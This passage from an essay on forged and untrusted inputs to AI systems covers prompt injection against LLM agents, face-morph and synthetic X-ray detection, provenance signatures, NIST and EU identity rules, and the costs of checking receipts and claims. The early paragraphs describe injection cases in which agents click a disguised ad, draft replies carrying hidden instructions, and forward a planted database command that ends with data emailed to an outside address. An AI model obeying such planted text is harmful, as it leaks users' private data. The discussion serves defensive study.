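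In the screen-based tests, Foerster and colleagues found that a page could also influence which planned branch the agent took. For example, the agent could click an advertisement made to look like a cookie notice because its plan included a step for dismissing such notices. The click was within the plan but could still take the agent to the attacker's website.

An agent can also pass on a forgery in the text it writes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that an attacker's email can alter a reply the reading model drafts, even if the planner never sees the draft. The reply might contain private data or new hidden instructions for the user's colleagues.

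Commands can also get through if a system starts treating untrusted data as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read a database containing a planted instruction, and a second passed the text to a third, which sent messages. The third agent treated everything it received as its user's request, so it also emailed the data to an outside address. Each agent individually followed CaMeL's rules. When the researchers made agents pass data separately from instructions, all the attacks in their benchmark failed, but the share of tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

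People can make the same mistake. Prudentia lets a user endorse an email once instead of approving ten separate actions based on it. This saves effort if the email is genuine, but endorsing a forgery gives it the same standing as the user's own words, much as a passport office's signature gives a morphed photo the standing of an official one.

### Proof of origin compared with detecting fakes

A detector checks an input for flaws, while proof of origin depends on who handled it, so the two miss different forgeries. A detector may catch a synthetic X-ray that a dishonest clinic has signed, but it will pass a real X-ray of the wrong patient. Proof of origin would accept the signed synthetic X-ray, but it can reveal the wrong patient if the scanner's signature also covers the patient's name and the hospital checked that name properly.

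Single-image morph detectors can catch up to 100% of morphs made with familiar software but sometimes under 40% of those made with unfamiliar software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Unveils Guidelines to Help Spot Face Morphing Attempts*. Every new generator can therefore make these detectors less accurate until their developers collect examples of its output. Two-image detectors are more consistent, but they need a second picture known to be genuine, so they depend on proof of origin.

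Better generators make it more rewarding to attack the step before signing, for instance by pointing a camera at a convincing picture on a screen, though they don't make the signature itself easier to fake. Signatures can also fail more suddenly than detectors. A detector tends to miss a growing share of fakes as generators improve, whereas a stolen key or a flaw like Nikon's can make thousands of signatures unreliable at once.

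Checking proof of origin can also produce false alarms. A genuine passport may fail its chip check because of an electrical fault or because the border agency lacks the right certificate. ICAO warns that an inspection system that treats every failure alike could send many travellers to a second check.

A detector can work on pictures that already exist. For example, a passport agency can run next year's software on this year's photographs, but it can't go back and supervise how people took them. Detection, unlike proof of origin, is also an option for the roughly 998 in 1,000 online images without Content Credentials.

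A signature's usefulness depends on how the system treats inputs without one. If a company pays signed and unsigned receipts on the same terms, a forger can leave the signature off. If it pays signed receipts automatically and examines the rest, honest employees benefit and forgers face closer checks, but this works only once most genuine receipts are signed.

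## Should gains in perception come with guarantees of authenticity?

One proposal is that when a system becomes accurate enough to act unattended, its operator should verify the source of its inputs before letting it do so. For example, a company would have to check that receipts are real before letting software pay claims that nobody reviews. The case for this is strongest where a mistake is very expensive or someone else bears the loss. For small payments, verifying the source can cost far more than the fraud it prevents.

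### Who would have to do what

A government could place the duty on the companies that develop models. Developers influence how a system treats its inputs. They can keep a user's request separate from the text of a web page, as CaMeL does, and preserve a file's signature instead of discarding it. But they don't control the inputs themselves. A company that trains a vision-language model can't choose which receipts its customers upload or make restaurants sign them. So a duty on developers could reasonably cover how AI agents handle commands, but not whether a receipt is genuine.

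When the stakes are high, the duty could instead fall on deployers, the organisations that use a system. Deployers often choose how inputs reach them. A passport office decides whether applicants may bring their own photographs, and an insurer decides whether to accept scans from claimants or only from hospitals. But deployers can't control every source, and an employer, for example, can't make a taxi driver abroad issue a signed receipt.

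The mildest version lets a deployer use inputs of unproven origin but limits what the software can do based on them alone. It might pay claims up to $50 and hold larger ones for a person to confirm, or take only reversible actions. Such a limit caps the loss from each forgery, but it won't necessarily deter forgers. Someone who can make a fake for $5 still has a reason to submit a $50 receipt, just as sellers in the ratings example kept buying cheap fake reviews after the platform gave ratings less weight.

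A government should apply whichever version of the rule it chooses to software that acts unattended, regardless of accuracy. A rule that took effect only at 99% accuracy would give companies a reason to keep less accurate software. Such software isn't reliably safer, as the old Gabor method's results on morphs showed.

### Why secure the origin first

Specialists already argue for parts of this in their own fields. According to RSNA, Tordjman and colleagues recommended two safeguards after their study of synthetic X-rays. One is an invisible watermark that embeds ownership or identity data in the image. The other is a signature attached automatically at capture and linked to the technologist, whom an investigator could then question. Ngan wants more trusted capture for passports in the long run. These recommendations apply to scans and passports in general and are not specific to software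 upgrades.

One reason to act before an upgrade is that forgeries may be harder to notice afterward. While managers still read receipts, a company has some idea how many are forged. Once they stop, a forged receipt looks like any other paid claim, and the company may never learn it has a problem. Delay can also have lasting effects, because any morphed photo that a passport office accepts in the meantime stays usable until the passport expires.

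The upgrade also saves money that could pay for checks on authenticity. In the earlier example, dropping the manager's review saved the company $3.40 a claim, and matching receipts to card payments would use only a few cents of that.

A company that loses money to forged receipts already has a reason to stop them, so a rule requiring guarantees of authenticity is easier to justify when the loss falls on somebody else. If a bank opens an account for an impostor, the person whose name is on it may spend months disputing the debts. A hospital saves some trouble by not digitally signing its scans, but its patients run the risk that a forged scan will lead to an unnecessary operation.

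### Would detection be cheaper?

Better detectors, or models trained to resist forgeries, might provide enough protection without requiring anything of honest users. In an optimistic version of this view, NIST hopes that morphs will stop working once software can tell twins apart. If that happens, agencies that paid for supervised photography will have wasted some of the money.

Detectors need updating as new kinds of fakes appear, and some forgeries, such as a real X-ray of the wrong person, contain nothing to detect.

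NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow an identity service to detect forgeries with software that accepts up to 10% of forged documents and rejects up to 10% of genuine ones. If 10,000 people applied for an account online, 100 of them with forged driving licences, software that only just met the standard would accept ten of the forgeries and reject 990 honest applicants.

The guidelines also require a remote liveness check that accepts fewer than 7% of attacks. This check doesn't stop a forger who prints their own photograph on a fake licence, because the person on camera is live and their face matches the document. It protects against a different fraud, in which someone uses another person's genuine licence. Multiplying the two rates therefore doesn't show that less than one forger in 100 would get through.

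Checking the applicant's details with an authoritative source helps more against the fake licence. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists this among the defences against forged documents. The check exposes an invented identity, though not a stolen one. If the document has a chip, the service can verify the chip's digital signature, and the 10% allowances don't apply to such cryptographic checks.

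### People who can't prove where something came from

Proving origin is harder for some honest people than for others. C2PA (2024) acknowledges, in assessing its own standard's possible harms, that people with older devices or limited internet access could be disadvantaged, and that some people may be unable to afford the tools. It responds that the standard doesn't rule out older devices and that guidance on basic versions would follow. That response is weak, because allowing older devices to sign photographs doesn't help people whose phones don't do so.

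The harm grows if people treat a missing provenance record as a sign of forgery. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that the absence of C2PA data can make a file appear less trustworthy. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, argues in *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) that nobody should automatically discredit content without provenance. Limiting reliance on unsigned files fits this advice better than banning it, because an unsigned photograph then leads to a closer look rather than rejection.

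Identity services face the same problem with people who have no identity documents. NIST recommends trusted referees to help applicants who can't complete the usual process, such as homeless people, people with disabilities and people displaced by natural disasters. It also recommends letting someone vouch for an applicant.

Forgers will ask for these exceptions too, so if a service offers a referee to applicants who failed an automated fraud check, NIST requires it to give the referee a summary of what went wrong. This should make the exception slower than the normal route but no easier to cheat. That depends on the referee, though, and the experienced loan reviewers noticed few of the forged bank statements.

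### Anonymity and who decides which signatures count

A signature that shows where a photograph came from may also show who took it. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* warns that provenance systems without safeguards could increase surveillance, which is a reasonable worry for a photographer documenting government abuses.

*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) identifies the certificate as the main difficulty. With the type that C2PA currently uses for signing, the issuer can always tell which person or device received it. Google's Pixel 10 phones use a new certificate for each picture, which stops viewers from linking two pictures to one phone but doesn't stop the issuer from tracing them.

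Paquin built a prototype of a stronger remedy based on a zero-knowledge proof, a way of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. Anyone can confirm that the file is unaltered and that the signer held a valid certificate from a trusted issuer, but they can't tell which certificate it was. Current checking software would need to be modified to read these proofs. Another drawback is that nobody can ask an untraceable photographer whether the scene was staged.

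The loss of anonymity is a serious objection to requiring signatures on everything that search engines and chatbots read. It matters much less for expense claims and passport applications, where people have to give their names anyway.

Somebody also has to decide whose signatures to trust, and a few organisations could end up with that power. C2PA notes that small or open-source tools may struggle to get onto its trust list, and that overly demanding certification requirements could keep newcomers out. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025) describes C2PA as made up mainly of technology and news media companies, and argues for building in a role for civil society.

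C2PA replies that its standard is open, so anyone can write software for it, but writing software doesn't put anyone on the list. A government could avoid the problem more directly by requiring evidence of origin without naming a technology. An insurer could then comply with a signed scan or a phone call to the hospital.

### Identity checks in the United States

NIST's guidelines for federal agencies' online services come close to the deployer version of the proposal. They require face comparison to have a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better and to reject no more than one genuine user in 100. In this revision, NIST added requirements on forged media and injected video, and it states that comparing faces doesn't prevent these attacks.

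NIST requires remote services to look for signs that the video isn't from a real camera, such as a virtual camera or a modified phone, and to analyse everything applicants submit for traces of forgery. It only recommends authenticating the camera or using device attestation, which give stronger evidence of the video's origin. Keeping these measures optional may be a reasonable compromise while many honest applicants have phones that would fail attestation, but it leaves services dependent on detectors that new generators can defeat.

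### European identity wallets

The European Union goes further in one respect. Its member states are introducing digital identity wallets, apps that hold a person's official identity data. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798*, adopted on 7 April 2026, covers people who set up a wallet remotely with an existing electronic ID that isn't secure enough by itself. When the extra checks involve a physical identity document, the service must authenticate the document's chip and read the reference photograph from it, rather than rely on a picture of the printed page.

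This is a clear case of pairing, because the software may compare faces only after the service has verified the origin of one of them. However, a morphed photograph in a genuine passport would still pass. The regulation also accepts either of two chip checks, and the simpler one verifies the signature but can't detect a copied chip. A copied chip would still contain the rightful owner's photograph, so an impostor would also have to pass the face comparison.

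Another clause bars people from this route if they originally got their electronic ID through automated face comparison. Without it, a forger who had fooled one automated check could use the resulting ID to help get a more trusted one.

The live video is harder to secure. According to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*, services that set up wallets need certification that they can detect injected video, which is again detection rather than proof of origin. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet onboarding can't wait for biometrics security standards completion* reports that the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, complained in 2025 that the standards behind such testing were too vague. Auditors could interpret the requirements differently, so two certified services might not be equally secure. The 2026 regulation adds its own requirements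 but builds on one of the standards the agencies criticised.

The regulation also requires services to give people explanations and remedies when a remote check fails. This helps people the software wrongly rejects, but it doesn't give a chip-reading phone to those who lack one.

### Marking outputs doesn't check inputs

The EU's AI Act addresses forgery through the tools that generate content rather than the systems that perceive it. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires companies that provide generators of synthetic images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty.

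Such marks could make some fakes easy to catch. If an image generator marks every receipt it draws, expense software can look for the mark. But Article 50 doesn't require people who receive images to check for one, and an unmarked receipt may still be fake, because the forger might have used a template website or a generator whose owner ignores the law.

Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, which can include realistic fake objects, must also disclose them. Personal use is exempt, but the European Commission counts an activity as professional if it regularly brings in money. In principle, the duty might therefore apply to an employee who fakes receipts every week.

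Other parts of the Act cover inputs but not their origin. Deployers of high-risk systems must ensure that input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative", to the extent that they control the data, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. A forged X-ray of a broken arm is still relevant to a claim for a broken arm. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems to guard, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err, but a model that reports the fracture shown in a forged X-ray has read the image correctly.

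A July 2026 amendment, summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Deployers could use the extra time to secure their inputs, but the Act's wording gives them little reason to.

### A $100 receipt and a $100,000 insurance claim

One rule for every kind of input would work badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one in 1,000 receipts submitted to an employer is a $100 forgery, and one in 1,000 claims submitted to an insurer is a $100,000 forgery. If nobody checks, forgery costs the employer an average of 10 cents a receipt and the insurer an average of $100 a claim.

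The employer handles a million receipts a year, and the insurer handles 500 claims. Both can contact the restaurant or hospital, which costs $20 per case and always exposes a forgery. They can also run a detector that flags 70% of forgeries and 5% of honest cases, then contact the restaurant or hospital only about the flagged cases. Or they can pay $20,000 a year for an automatic link to card or hospital records, which stops 90% of forgeries.

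| Remedy | Cost per receipt | Loss avoided per receipt | Cost per insurance claim | Loss avoided per insurance claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, then contact the source if flagged | $1.01 | $0.07 | $1.01 | $70 |
| Contact the source every time | $20 | $0.10 | $20 | $100 |
| Automatic link to records | $0.02 | $0.09 | $40 | $90 |

For receipts, only the automatic link is worth its cost. All three remedies are worth their cost for insurance claims, but contacting the hospital every time leaves the insurer $80 a claim better off than the next best remedy.

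These results can reverse at different volumes. An employer with only 10,000 receipts a year would pay $2 a receipt for the link to avoid a loss of 9 cents a receipt, so it would do better to accept the forgeries, which would cost about $1,000 a year. An insurer with 5,000 claims would pay only $4 a claim for the link, making it a slightly better choice than contacting hospitals.

The small employer and the insurer can both reduce their losses by limiting how much they pay on unverified evidence. The employer could cap automatic payments at $200 per person per month for receipts that don't match a card payment. Someone who submits ten fake $100 receipts in a month would get $200 instead of $1,000. The insurer could pay $5,000 at once for urgent treatment and hold the rest until the hospital confirms the scan. This would limit a forger to $5,000, but an honest claimant would have to wait a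 few days for most of the money.

The table assumes that the share of forgeries stays the same. If employees learn that nobody checks receipts and the forged share rises from 0.1% to more than about 1.8%, the detector becomes worth its cost for receipts too. The employer will notice the change only if it keeps contacting the merchants named on a random sample of the receipts it reimburses.
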